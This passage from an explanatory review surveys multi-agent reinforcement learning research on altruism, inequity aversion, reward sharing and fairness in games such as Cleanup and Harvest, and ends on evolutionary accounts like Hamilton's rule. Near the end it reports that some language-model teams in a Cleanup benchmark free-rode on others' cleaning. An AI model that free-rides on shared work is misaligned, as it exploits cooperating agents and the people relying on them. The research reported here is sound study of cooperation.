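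The second difficulty is showing that cooperation wins from any starting point, since nobody can try them all. The researchers chose one that they expected to be hard: agents that had already learned to be selfish. If these agents come round, others probably will too, although one hard start is not the same as every start. The procedure has three stages:

1. Train one agent alone, then add others one at a time until the group is complete. Each agent keeps all its own reward.
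2. Lower s in steps, continuing each time with the policies from the step before. In the seven-agent games, the steps run from 0.77 down to 0.14.
3. Find the s with the highest average combined reward. Then take the largest s whose average is not significantly lower, according to Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with one reference.

Each agent had its own neural network and learned with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. The researchers trained for 9,000 episodes at every stage and repeated the whole process with five random seeds.

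### Three games, two of them dilemmas

The games come from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments. Commons Harvest is much like Lupu and Precup's orchard game, and Cleanup is the river-cleaning game that Chelărescu used. In Externality Mushrooms, a mushroom's colour determines which agents it rewards. The last column below shows each estimate converted into λ.

| Game | Agents | Self-interest level | Equivalent λ |
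|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.40 to 0.33 |
| Cleanup | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.50 to 0.40 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | none found | none found |

In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents left enough apples for the orchard to regrow, but groups of five to seven stripped it. Whoever picks an apple gets all of it, while everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth, so the picker bears a smaller share of that loss as the group grows. Reward exchange reversed the collapse quite suddenly, with the group's combined reward rising from 208 at s = 0.46 to 295 at 0.33 and 540 at 0.29.

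Even the recovered groups collected less than a single agent did alone in the orchard. With rewards shared equally, all seven agents would have gained if six had waited in an empty corner. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty independent learners have in coordinating.

Cleanup improved more gradually, from 3,646 at s = 0.33 to 4,173 at 0.29 and 4,613 at 0.25. In a recording made before the exchange, three agents cleaned at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only once the apples stopped growing. After the exchange, one of them cleaned full time and lived entirely on its share of the others' apples. The measure does not account for this unequal burden.

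A lower level for Cleanup makes sense, because an agent has to stop picking to clean and at least two must clean at once to reduce the pollution, whereas an agent in the orchard only has to leave a few apples behind. But the evidence for a difference between the two games is thin. The fall from 4,613 to 4,173 had a p-value of 0.06, which counts as significant only because the researchers set their cut-off at 0.1. With the more usual 0.05, both games would have had the same estimate.

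These levels look very demanding next to the warehouse's 0.75 mostly because the groups differ in size. A seven-robot warehouse with a fixed total benefit would have a level of 1/3. The λ values in the table are also not far above the warehouse's λ of 1/3.

Externality Mushrooms turned out not to be a social dilemma, because even a purely selfish agent usually scores higher over a whole episode by eating green mushrooms, which benefit the whole group. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2 points split among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones later gains from those that the others eat. Agents trained without the gradual build-up of players still ate almost nothing but red mushrooms.

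PPO missed this because the benefit arrives many steps later. Agents that had first played alone, when a green mushroom was worth 2 points to them, kept eating green mushrooms as others joined. Sharing rewards then slightly lowered the total. So the red-eaters had failed to learn what was good for them, and an experimenter who looked only at their behaviour could easily have mistaken this for a selfish refusal to make a sacrifice.

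The researchers checked which games were real dilemmas by mixing cooperative and selfish policies in every proportion and measuring what each kind earned. In Commons Harvest, each extra cooperator raised the group's total, yet an agent always earned more by defecting. In Externality Mushrooms, the group's total was highest with one defector.

They also trained agents without first letting the group become selfish. These agents learned each game alone, then joined the full group directly with s fixed. They never learned to cooperate when they kept all of their own reward, but they did at s* and, more slowly, at a value slightly above it. The published levels are therefore somewhat conservative, because they measure what it takes to reform agents that are already selfish. In both dilemmas, agents did best at s*, even better than with a group reward. This is likely because the learning signal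 was clearer, which is also why OpenAI started with a low team spirit.

### The selfishness level

Measuring a dilemma by how much concern for others it takes to solve it goes back at least to *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011). Apt and Schäfer add a fraction α of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total is a Nash equilibrium. A high selfishness level therefore means a hard game, the opposite of a high self-interest level.

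For a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfishness level is c/(b − c), which is 0.5 in the warehouse. At that level, the player counts its own parcels 1.5 times and its partner's 0.5 times, because the group's total includes the player's own payoff. The ratio of the partner's weight to the player's own is again 1/3.

When each of n players gives b to every other player by cooperating, the level is c/(b(n − 1) − c), which falls as the group grows. In the public goods game, players pay into a pot that is multiplied by m and split equally. The level is then (1 − m/n)/(m − 1), which rises with group size. If the pot doubles contributions, for example, the level is 0.5 with four players and 0.8 with ten. Cooperation is therefore easier in larger groups when each added player receives the full benefit b, but harder when a fixed benefit is split among more players.

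Apt and Schäfer require only that a good equilibrium exist. The crate job has a selfishness level of zero because lifting together is already stable, even though staying apart is stable too. Willis and colleagues object that players may then fail to reach the good outcome, so they require cooperation to be the best choice whatever the others do.

### When more concern makes things worse

Apt and Schäfer prove that if a best outcome is stable at one value of α, it remains stable at every higher value. But extra concern for others may still do harm by also stabilising outcomes that selfish agents would have abandoned.

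Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, found this in games where agents choose routes or other shared resources that slow down as more agents use them. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, restate the result in a form that matches λ. When every agent gives the others' delays the same weight, the price of anarchy across all such games with linear delays is:

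(5 + 4λ) / (2 + λ)

It rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for agents that count everyone's delay equally.

One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows how this can happen. Suppose three robots cross a warehouse that has three corridors and three lifts. A corridor delays each robot in it by 1.5 minutes for every robot using it, and a lift by 1 minute for every robot using it. Each robot has a short route and a long one:

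| Robot | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| A | Corridor 1, lift 1 | Corridors 2 and 3, lift 2 |
| B | Corridor 2, lift 2 | Corridors 3 and 1, lift 3 |
| C | Corridor 3, lift 3 | Corridors 1 and 2, lift 1 |

If all three robots take their short routes, their paths don't overlap and each needs 2.5 minutes, for a total of 7.5. If all three take their long routes, every corridor holds two robots. Each robot then spends 3 minutes in each of two corridors and 1 minute in a lift, so each needs 7 minutes, for a total of 21.

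If only A switches from the long route to the short one, corridor 1 has three robots in it and lift 1 has two, so A needs 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 minutes and saves half a minute. B loses as much time in corridor 1 as it gains in corridor 3. C's total corridor time doesn't change either, but C now has to share its lift, which adds 1 minute. A selfish robot in A's position would switch, but one with λ above 0.5 would not, because saving itself half a minute would delay C by a minute.

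Each robot reasons correctly about its own move, but all three stay stuck at nearly three times the necessary delay. Selfish robots can't get stuck this way because the short route is quicker for each of them whatever the others do.

The trap depends on there being few enough robots for each to affect the others noticeably, on their routes overlapping in an awkward way, and on the robots considering moves one at a time. If they could agree to switch together, the problem would disappear. They also have to end up on the long routes, since the short routes are an equilibrium too. The formula describes the worst equilibrium rather than the likely one. In the best equilibrium, total delay is at most 2/(1 + λ) times the minimum, so at λ = 1 some equilibrium is optimal.

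Changing the game can reverse the result. If every agent picks just one resource from the same list, the worst equilibrium in which agents do not randomise improves with concern for others. Its price of anarchy is 4/(3 + λ), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as λ rises from 0 to 1. When agents share the cost of a facility, concern for others makes the worst equilibrium worse, and the effect is much larger. Suppose three firms split the 6-point bill for an expensive depot when one costing 1 point would serve them all. A firm that leaves alone saves 1 point, but the other two now pay 3 each instead of 2. With λ above 0.5, each firm stays to spare the others that increase, so all three keep using the expensive depot.

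In these examples every agent is equally considerate. A group that mixes altruistic and selfish agents can do worse than a wholly selfish one. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) shows this in a model of road traffic where each driver alone has a negligible effect on delays. If all drivers take account of the delay they cause, total delay is as low as possible. If only half do, and delays grow linearly with traffic, total delay can be up to 1.5 times what it would be if all were selfish. By comparison, the total delay of wholly selfish traffic can be up to 4/3 of the minimum. The possible harm from mixing falls to zero as the altruistic share approaches zero or one.

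Brown's worst cases can occur with only three parallel roads, but only if the altruistic and selfish vehicles don't all have access to the same ones. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, show that turning some selfish vehicles into altruistic ones, however few, never increases the total delay if two conditions hold. The network must consist of roads joined end to end or side by side, and both groups must be able to use every physically possible route. A city that kept its altruistic self-driving cars off certain roads would lose that guarantee.

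## Cleanup: unpaid work for the group and the question of fairness

Some jobs benefit a whole group but bring no direct reward to the agent that does them. Agents that care about one another may get such a job done and still leave the same agent to do it every time. Researchers mostly study this problem in Cleanup, the river-cleaning game that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*.

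### The river and the orchard

Five agents play Cleanup on a grid with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. Each apple an agent eats is worth 1 point, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Waste builds up in the river until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and stop growing at 40%. Every episode starts at that level, so no agent can eat until at least one of them removes some of the waste.

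An agent cleans by firing a beam that removes waste a short distance ahead. It has to leave the orchard to do this, and it earns nothing for cleaning. Every agent also has a second beam, which fines another agent 50 points and takes 1 point from the agent that fires it.

Hughes and colleagues paired Cleanup with a version of Harvest, the orchard game in which Lupu and Precup tested gifts. An empty spot has a 5% chance per step of growing a new apple if at least three apples remain nearby. The chance falls to 2% with two apples, 0.5% with one and zero with none. In this version, the beam fines its target instead of removing it from the game.

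In Harvest, selfish learners overpick because each apple gives an immediate reward, while the shared loss comes later. In Cleanup, an agent that leaves to clean may return after the agents that stayed in the orchard have eaten most of the new apples. Staying brings a quicker and larger reward, so training favours it, but the apples stop growing if every agent learns to stay.

Hughes and colleagues confirmed that both games are social dilemmas by testing mixed groups of cooperative and selfish agents. For Cleanup, they created free riders by taking away some agents' ability to clean, and used a small group reward to encourage the rest to clean. An agent earned more by free-riding as long as some others cleaned, but if nobody cleaned, nobody earned anything.

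Selfish learners sometimes still clean the river. When Wei and colleagues trained pairs of selfish agents, one agent learned to clean and the other to free-ride in all ten runs.

### A dislike of being ahead or behind

Hughes and colleagues gave their agents inequity aversion, a preference against unequal rewards. They took the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, whose model explains how people behave in laboratory games about sharing money:

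total reward = own reward − α × average shortfall − β × average lead

An agent's shortfall against another agent is how much less it earns than the other, and its lead is how much more it earns. Each is zero if the difference goes the other way, and both are averaged over all the other agents. The weight α sets how much the agent dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. The researchers loosely call these dislikes envy and guilt.

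Suppose a cleaner earns 2 points and a picker earns 8. The picker is 6 points ahead, so its total reward is 8 − 6β. If the two shared the work and earned 5 each, there would be no gap, and each would have a total of 5. The picker prefers this equal split only if 8 − 6β is less than 5, so β must exceed 0.5. The cleaner's total is 2 − 6α, so it prefers the equal split whatever its α.

The rule λ > c/b gives the same threshold. While the picker is ahead of its one partner, its total reward is (1 − β) × own + β × other, which gives the same incentives as weighting the partner's score by λ = β/(1 − β). Moving to the equal split takes 3 points from the picker and gives 3 to the cleaner, so λ must exceed 1, which means β must exceed 0.5. When an agent is behind, its total reward is (1 + α) × own − α × other. The other's score now has a negative weight, so the agent can raise its total reward by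 lowering that score.

A lone cleaner's low score affects each picker less in a larger group. If four pickers have 8 points each and one cleaner has 2, an equal split would give everyone 6.8, so each picker would lose 1.2. Each picker is 6 points ahead of the cleaner but level with the other three pickers, so its average lead over the other four agents is 1.5. It therefore prefers the equal split only if β exceeds 1.2/1.5, or 0.8.

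In a Markov game, agents score at different moments, so a step-by-step comparison would make whoever ate last look rich. Hughes and colleagues compare running totals instead:

running total now = decay factor × previous running total + reward now

They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Even a β far below 0.5 can have a large effect here, because the penalty applies again at every step while an apple remains in the running total. Suppose the running total shrinks by 5% a step. One apple then contributes 1 at the first step, 0.95 at the second, about 0.9 at the third and so on, for a sum of 20. At β = 0.05, an agent that is ahead of all the others loses 20 × 0.05 = 1 point in penalties for eating that apple, which is as much as the apple was worth.

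### Which dislike helps in which game

Hughes and colleagues tested agents that disliked being ahead of others and agents that disliked being behind, separately and in groups of five. In Cleanup, the agents that disliked being ahead kept the river clean and scored much higher than selfish agents. Two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Agents that disliked being behind did no better than selfish ones.

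Harvest gave the opposite result. A dislike of being ahead helped a little, but a dislike of being behind helped a lot, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined the others for overpicking until they picked less. However, the fines took away a large part of what the group gained from the extra apples.

The researchers attribute this to what the agents have to learn. Harvest agents have to stop overpicking, and a fine straight after they overpick discourages it. A fine is less useful in Cleanup, where agents have to start cleaning, because it doesn't make cleaning more attractive. But a picker that dislikes being ahead can discover that cleaning shrinks its lead by giving the others more to eat.

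The penalty for inequality also helps because it arrives soon after one agent pulls ahead, whereas the damage from overpicking or a neglected river takes a long time to lower an agent's own score. When the researchers delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared.

In a simpler test, two agents were in separate rooms, and one could press a button to send all its remaining apples to the other. Selfish agents did not press the button. Agents that disliked being ahead pressed it significantly more often, although doing so could only lower their own scores. In another version, agents that disliked being behind pressed a button that removed a richer agent's apples, without gaining any themselves.

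Agents that dislike being ahead of others are easy to exploit, and in Cleanup this dislike worked only when a large part of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues left open whether such preferences could evolve, and later experiments examined this in the same games.

Policing by fines may not be reliable either. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained seven agents with the same inequity-aversion formula in a similar Harvest game. The agents fined one another or almost stopped harvesting, and the group's average score was −1,935.

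### A target for dividing reward

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave each agent a target for how reward should be divided between itself and others. Psychologists call a person's preference about this their social value orientation. The agent compares its target with a reward angle:

reward angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

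The angle is 0° if the others get nothing, 45° if the agent earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if the agent itself gets nothing. For the picker on 8 points it is 14°, and for the cleaner on 2 it is 76°. The agent's total reward falls as it gets further from its target:

total reward = own reward − w × |target angle − reward angle|

With a target of 45°, the picker and the cleaner are both 31° off and receive the same penalty. With a target of 90°, the picker is 76° off and the cleaner only 14°, so the penalty pushes both towards giving reward away. The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so rewards of 20 and 80 would bring the same penalties as 2 and 8.

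The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode. In some populations every agent had the same target, while in others the targets varied around a mean. The table gives results for Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. An equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same, and 0 means one agent got everything.

| Targets | Cleanup: group total | Cleanup: equality | HarvestPatch: group total | HarvestPatch: equality |
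|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | −9.9 | 0.16 | 587.6 | 0.90 |
| All 45° | 1.1 | 0.54 | 665.9 | 0.97 |
| All 90° | 563.8 | 0.41 | 1,552.7 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 6.3 | 0.38 | 764.1 | 0.95 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 318.5 | 0.64 | 860.9 | 0.91 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,938.5 | 0.87 | 1,167.9 | 0.76 |

When all 30 agents had a target of 90°, most of them worked for the group and a few collected most of the reward. Every agent had an incentive to leave the reward to others, but some agents had to receive it. McKee and colleagues point out that the group total, the usual measure of success, can hide this kind of inequality.

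In Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° beat the pure altruists on both measures. In HarvestPatch, they shared more equally but earned about a quarter less. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the mixing, because no population had every agent at a target of 75°. At 45°, where there were both mixed and uniform populations, mixing made almost no difference to the total in Cleanup.

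Within one mixed population, agents with higher, more altruistic targets did more of the unpaid cleaning, though without the extreme split between workers and eaters. They also tended to leave for the river while apples were still in view, instead of waiting for the orchard to run out.

A follow-up, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, dropped the target and used the angle to set weights:

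total reward = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × average reward of the others

This gives the same incentives as weighting the others' average reward by λ = tan θ, so an agent at 45° weights its own reward and the others' average equally. The researchers used Externality Mushrooms and grid versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not Cleanup. Agents with different angles again learned different behaviour.

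They then trained a new, selfish agent with these varied partners and tested it with strangers. In games with several equilibria, such as the Stag Hunt, the agent learned to adjust to its partner, which helped with some strangers. In the other games it settled on one fixed policy and did poorly. Other experiments have tested how people judge agents with different orientations.

### Adding fairness to altruism

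An agent with λ = 1 is indifferent between scores of 8 and 2 and scores of 5 and 5, because both add up to 10. Wei and colleagues changed the sum so that equal scores count for more:

total reward = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on the agent's own reward, and ρ controls the agent's aversion to inequality. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. If α and ρ are both 0.5, the equal split is still worth 5 to each agent, but the split of 8 and 2 is worth only 4.5. Lower values of ρ widen the gap. Wei and colleagues apply the formula to expected future returns, whereas Hughes and colleagues use running totals that cover only the past.

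Pairs of agents trained in a hard version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. The experiment used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, and each method ran ten times. An agent counted as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode. The last column of the table is 1 if both agents cleaned equally and 0 if one did all the cleaning.

| What the agents learned from | Runs in which both cleaned | Group's points per step | Cleaning actions per step | How evenly they shared the cleaning |
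|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Group reward | 0 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Own reward only | 0 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Pairs with a group reward cleaned nearly as often as pairs with the new formula, but one agent did all the cleaning. They scored 42% less than the new-formula pairs, which shared the work. The difference in score was smaller with a reliable beam, when both agents cleaned in six out of ten runs.

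When the researchers made altruism stronger, the agents cleaned more, but at the extreme both the work and the rewards became very unequal. Lowering the other setting, ρ, made both more equal and left the amount of cleaning about the same.

Even the chosen settings, α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, allow self-sacrifice. The picker, which gets 8 points, values the unequal split at about 3.2, so it would prefer 5 each. The cleaner puts more weight on its partner's reward than on its own, so it values the same split at about 5.5 and would rather go on cleaning. The pressure to share the work therefore comes from the picker.

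Xu and colleagues, who gave the example of the kidney donor, argue that altruism needs a fairness condition because it otherwise puts too much of the cost on a few agents. Their objective uses logarithms:

objective = log(own expected return) + α × sum of log(others' expected returns)

In this formula, α is the weight on others. Because the formula uses logarithms, a small gain counts four times as much for an agent with 2 points as for one with 8. At α = 1, scores of 8 and 2 are worth log 16, while 5 and 5 are worth log 25. Even 4.1 each would be better than 8 and 2, so agents with this α would accept a lower total in exchange for a more equal split.

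The researchers trained groups of seven agents in Cleanup, with episodes of only 100 steps. At α = 1, groups with the logarithmic objective ate about 120 apples per episode, divided fairly evenly. Groups that maximised the plain sum ate about 40. Only two of their agents learned to pick apples, and the others cleaned or did nothing.

The difference in apples is surprising, because the policy with the highest total is by definition the best one for the plain sum. The plain-sum groups must have failed to learn it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that shared rewards add to learning, which the logarithmic objective reduces by dividing each agent's part of the signal by its expected return. They acknowledge that newer algorithms might have done better with the plain sum, so the experiment is weak evidence that fairness raises the total.

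In the main experiment, groups with α = 0.7 ate the most apples. Even with logarithms, groups with full concern for others (α = 1) ate the fewest apples and were the least equal.

### What a group total can hide

With longer training, agents that maximise a simple sum of their own and others' rewards can learn to collect a lot of apples, but a few agents can still end up doing most of the cleaning. Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five for 5 million steps. The most productive agents added a multiple of the others' average reward to their own, and together they collected 1,530 apples. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. The richest collected a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the poorest earned nothing during the whole run.

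Another group made two changes to inequity aversion. Its agents estimated one another's rewards from behaviour, and they compared expected rewards as well as past ones. Each agent collected about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The total was about 12% lower, but each agent earned about 270 points.

Counting expected rewards corrects a flaw in the running totals, which make an agent that has just eaten seem far ahead of one that is cleaning, even if apples are about to grow for the cleaner. When Mohamed and colleagues combined running totals with a strong dislike of being ahead, the agents stopped eating.

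Where agents start can determine which of them does the cleaning. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes a four-agent version of Cleanup in which two agents always start near the orchard and two near the waste. When trained for the collective reward, one of the agents near the orchard learned to monopolise the apples, and one of those near the waste learned to spend most of its time cleaning. The paper's method, which also takes fairness into account, left the worst-off agent better off than training for the collective reward did.

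An unequal division of work can be acceptable. A full-time cleaner wastes no time travelling between the river and the orchard, and a company that owns all the agents may not care which of them eats the apples. The inequality matters much more if the agents work for different people, because the cleaner's owner then gets little or nothing and has good reason to withdraw the agent. That could leave everyone without apples.

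Sharing the work equally may reduce the group's total score only slightly. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had one language model write a program to control ten agents in Cleanup, while a second model improved the instructions and tools the first one used. The aim was to maximise either the group's total score or the score of the worst-off agent. In this version, each use of the cleaning beam deducts 1 point. The table shows averages over two runs.

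| Model writing the program | Aim | Group's points per step | Equality | Worst-off agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Group total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Group total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

When the aim was to maximize the group's total, the second model proposed fixed roles, with some agents always cleaning. In three of the four runs that aimed to help the worst-off agent, it proposed taking turns. In the fourth, all the agents alternated between cleaning together and eating together. The fairer programs lowered the total by 1% with Gemini and 18% with Sonnet. Gallego attributes the larger drop to Sonnet's difficulty in implementing such schemes.

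Because each of these programs controlled all ten agents, no agent could refuse its turn the way an independent agent could. Mohamed and colleagues found turn-taking much harder to learn in Escape Room, where the same agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. Keeping a record of each agent's rewards from earlier episodes spread the penalty among them, but the group then fell well short of the best possible total because the agents had no signal showing whose turn it was.

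Equality scores can also mislead. In one of Gallego's comparison runs, every agent cleaned and none ate, which gave perfect equality but a group score of −2.87 per step. Agents can also earn equal rewards while doing unequal work. Wei and colleagues found that their inequity-averse pairs reduced the gap in rewards mainly because the free rider left some apples for the cleaner, not because it cleaned more.

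When fewer agents clean, the cleaners may be specialising or the others may be free-riding. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had to distinguish between these explanations in *OpenSocialJax* when they tested language models in an extended version of Cleanup, where agents must discover which tools remove which kinds of waste. Teams of five copies of the same model played five trials on the same map. The researchers calculated the effective number of cleaners by dividing 1 by the sum of the agents' squared shares of the cleaning. This number is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does all the cleaning.

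This number fell over the trials for nearly every model. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept both their total cleaning and their scores high, which suggests specialisation. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which suggests free-riding.

Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning and scored far lower than it had in a team of its own copies, while the models that cleaned the least gained the most. The mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Opus 5.5's, so the total did not show that one agent was bearing most of the burden.

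In an extended version of Harvest, a single agent could not protect the group in the same way. Opus 5.5 wrote in its notes that others took the apples it left to regrow, and then it stopped leaving them. The mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as teams made up only of the other models.

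## Altruism that evolves in a population of learning agents

Hughes and colleagues chose the weights for their inequity-averse agents by trying many combinations. Evolution might produce such weights without a designer, but if helpers earn less than free riders, and the agents that earn the most leave the most copies, helping should die out. Biologists have studied this problem since the 1960s, and the conditions they found for the survival of helping that disadvantages the helper also apply to populations of learning agents.

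### Hamilton's rule

A gene that makes an animal help others can spread even if the helper has fewer offspring, provided enough of the help goes to other carriers of the gene. Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, gives the condition:

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses and b is the number the recipient gains. The relatedness r is roughly the probability that the recipient shares the gene.

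Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate the rule with a lioness that feeds her sister's starving cub. The cub would otherwise die, so b is 1. Suppose her own healthy cub becomes 10% less likely to survive, so c is 0.1. The average relatedness between an aunt and a full sister's offspring is 0.25, so r × b is 0.25 and the gene spreads. If c were 0.4, it would die out. (Butler and Egerstedt set r at 0.5, which is the upper limit for this relationship, and c at 0.25. With the average r, their lioness would only break even.)

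The rule has the same form as λb > c, but a designer uses λ to change what an agent learns to maximise, whereas r describes who receives the help. The gene can spread even if the lioness doesn't value her sister's offspring.

Engineers can still use Hamilton's rule to set how much weight a robot gives to another robot's benefit. Butler and Egerstedt replace relatedness, r, with the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of the helper's own. When two simulated robots had to swap places, the one with the less important task backed away from its goal to let the other pass.

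In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested when altruism evolves in simulated robots. Robots in groups of eight pushed food items to a wall, and each robot's neural network determined whether it kept the reward for an item or gave a reward to the other seven. The researchers controlled relatedness (r) by varying the number of clones in each group. They tested 25 combinations of r and the cost-to-benefit ratio of sharing (c/b), with 20 populations for each, over 500 generations. Sharing became common wherever r exceeded c/b and almost disappeared wherever r was lower. Where the two were equal, robots still shared about half of all items, as in the first generation.

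### Helpers have to meet helpers

Biologists call it kin selection when helping spreads because the help goes to relatives. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) argue in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* that family ties are only one way to direct help towards helpers. They use a game in which group members can give something up to produce a benefit that everyone shares.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point by helping and produces 3 points, which its group of five splits equally. The helper gets 0.6 back, so helping leaves it 0.4 worse off. In a group with three helpers, everyone receives 1.8 points, but each helper has lost 1 and keeps only 0.8.

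If groups form at random from a large population, helpers and free riders have the same number of helpers among their partners on average. Both receive the same amount from others, so the helpers always end up 0.4 points behind. Selection removes the helpers, even though a population of helpers would earn 2 points each and a population of free riders would earn nothing.

Helpers can win only if they meet more helpers than free riders do. For a group of N, the average difference must satisfy:

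extra helpers among a helper's partners > N × c/b − 1

In the example this is 5/3 − 1, or about 0.67 of the four partners. Biologists call this tendency of similar individuals to meet "assortment". It arises when relatives live near or recognise one another. Group selection, in which more successful groups contribute more to the next generation, also depends on assortment. Free riders do better than helpers within every mixed group, but groups with many helpers outgrow groups with few. Fletcher and Doebeli regard kin selection and group selection as different ways to account for the same requirement.

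### Fast learning inside slow evolution

The robots in the foraging experiment did not learn during their lifetimes. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) combined evolution with reinforcement learning. Their agents played Cleanup and Harvest, the two games that Hughes and colleagues also used.

Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a small reward network, which determined how much the agents' rewards mattered to it:

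total reward = own environment reward + u

u = v₁ × max(0, S₁) + v₂ × max(0, S₂)

S₁ and S₂ are each a weighted sum of five numbers, one per player, plus a constant. Evolution could adjust all the weights and constants, 14 values in total. A positive v₁ with positive weights on the other players makes an agent value their rewards, much like a positive λ. If S₁ is the others' average minus the agent's own number, a negative v₁ penalizes the agent for being behind. Evolution could therefore produce several of the preferences that other researchers had designed by hand.

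The researchers tried two versions of the five numbers. The retrospective version used the same kind of running total of past rewards as Hughes and colleagues' agents, but here the total shrank by 2.5% per step. The prospective version used each player's own estimate of its future environment reward.

Each game had five players drawn from a population of 50 agents, and 500 games ran in parallel. After each game, reinforcement learning adjusted the players' policies to increase their total reward. Evolution worked much more slowly, replacing agents that had poor results with copies of more successful ones and making small random changes to the copies' reward networks. The copies also inherited what the originals had learned.

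Selection used a moving average of environment reward only (apples eaten minus points lost through fines), so an agent could not survive by evolving a reward network that simply gave it a large u.

### Five ways to run the population

In the simplest conditions, agents either had no reward network or had their own, and the researchers drew the five players for each game at random. Under assortative matching, the researchers ranked agents by recent cooperativeness and put agents of similar rank in the same game. In Cleanup, the ranking depended on how many steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last game. In Harvest, it depended on how far the agent's score had fallen below the group's average.

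In the last condition, the researchers kept the reward networks in a separate population from the agents. They drew one network for each game and gave it to all five players. They selected the reward networks by the group's combined environment reward, but still selected policies by each agent's own environment reward.

| Reward network | Matching | Group's reward in Cleanup | Group's reward in Harvest |
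|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| One shared by all five | Random | Very high | Very high |

A group scores 400 in Harvest if everyone picks as fast as possible. The retrospective version of the shared networks did about as well as Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents, and no one had to choose the weights.

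Random matching fails to produce altruism for the reason the five-robot example suggests. An agent whose reward network leads it to clean gives its companions more apples, but those companions are no more likely to clean than any other agent's companions. The cleaner eats less than the free riders, so its reward network is copied less often. Wang and colleagues found that reward networks evolved under random matching tended to become selfish.

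Putting cleaners together did not help agents that had no reward network. Each of these agents still learned only from its own apples, and it gets more of them by staying in the orchard, whoever the other players are. Learning probably removed the habit of cleaning faster than selection could spread it.

When agents share a reward network, any preference for helping is common to the whole group. In the robot example, a network that makes all five robots help earns the group 10 points, while a network that makes them selfish earns nothing. Free-riding policies could still spread, because policies were selected on individual scores. But a copied free rider then had to learn under a network that rewarded it for the others' apples, which probably limited the damage.

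In these two games, help that left the helper worse off persisted when selection acted on the group's result or when helpers played with other helpers. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports that altruistic motives did not evolve in this experiment when fitness depended only on individual rewards. That summary omits the assortative condition, in which cooperation evolved even though selection used individual scores.

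It is less clear which part of the shared condition mattered, because it both gave all five players the same network and selected networks on the group's total score. When all five players have the same network, their average score is a fifth of the group's total, so selecting on either measure should favour the same networks. If each player had its own network but selection used the group's total, helping would no longer put a network at a disadvantage. Either change might have been enough alone, but the experiment did not test them separately.

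### What the networks came to value

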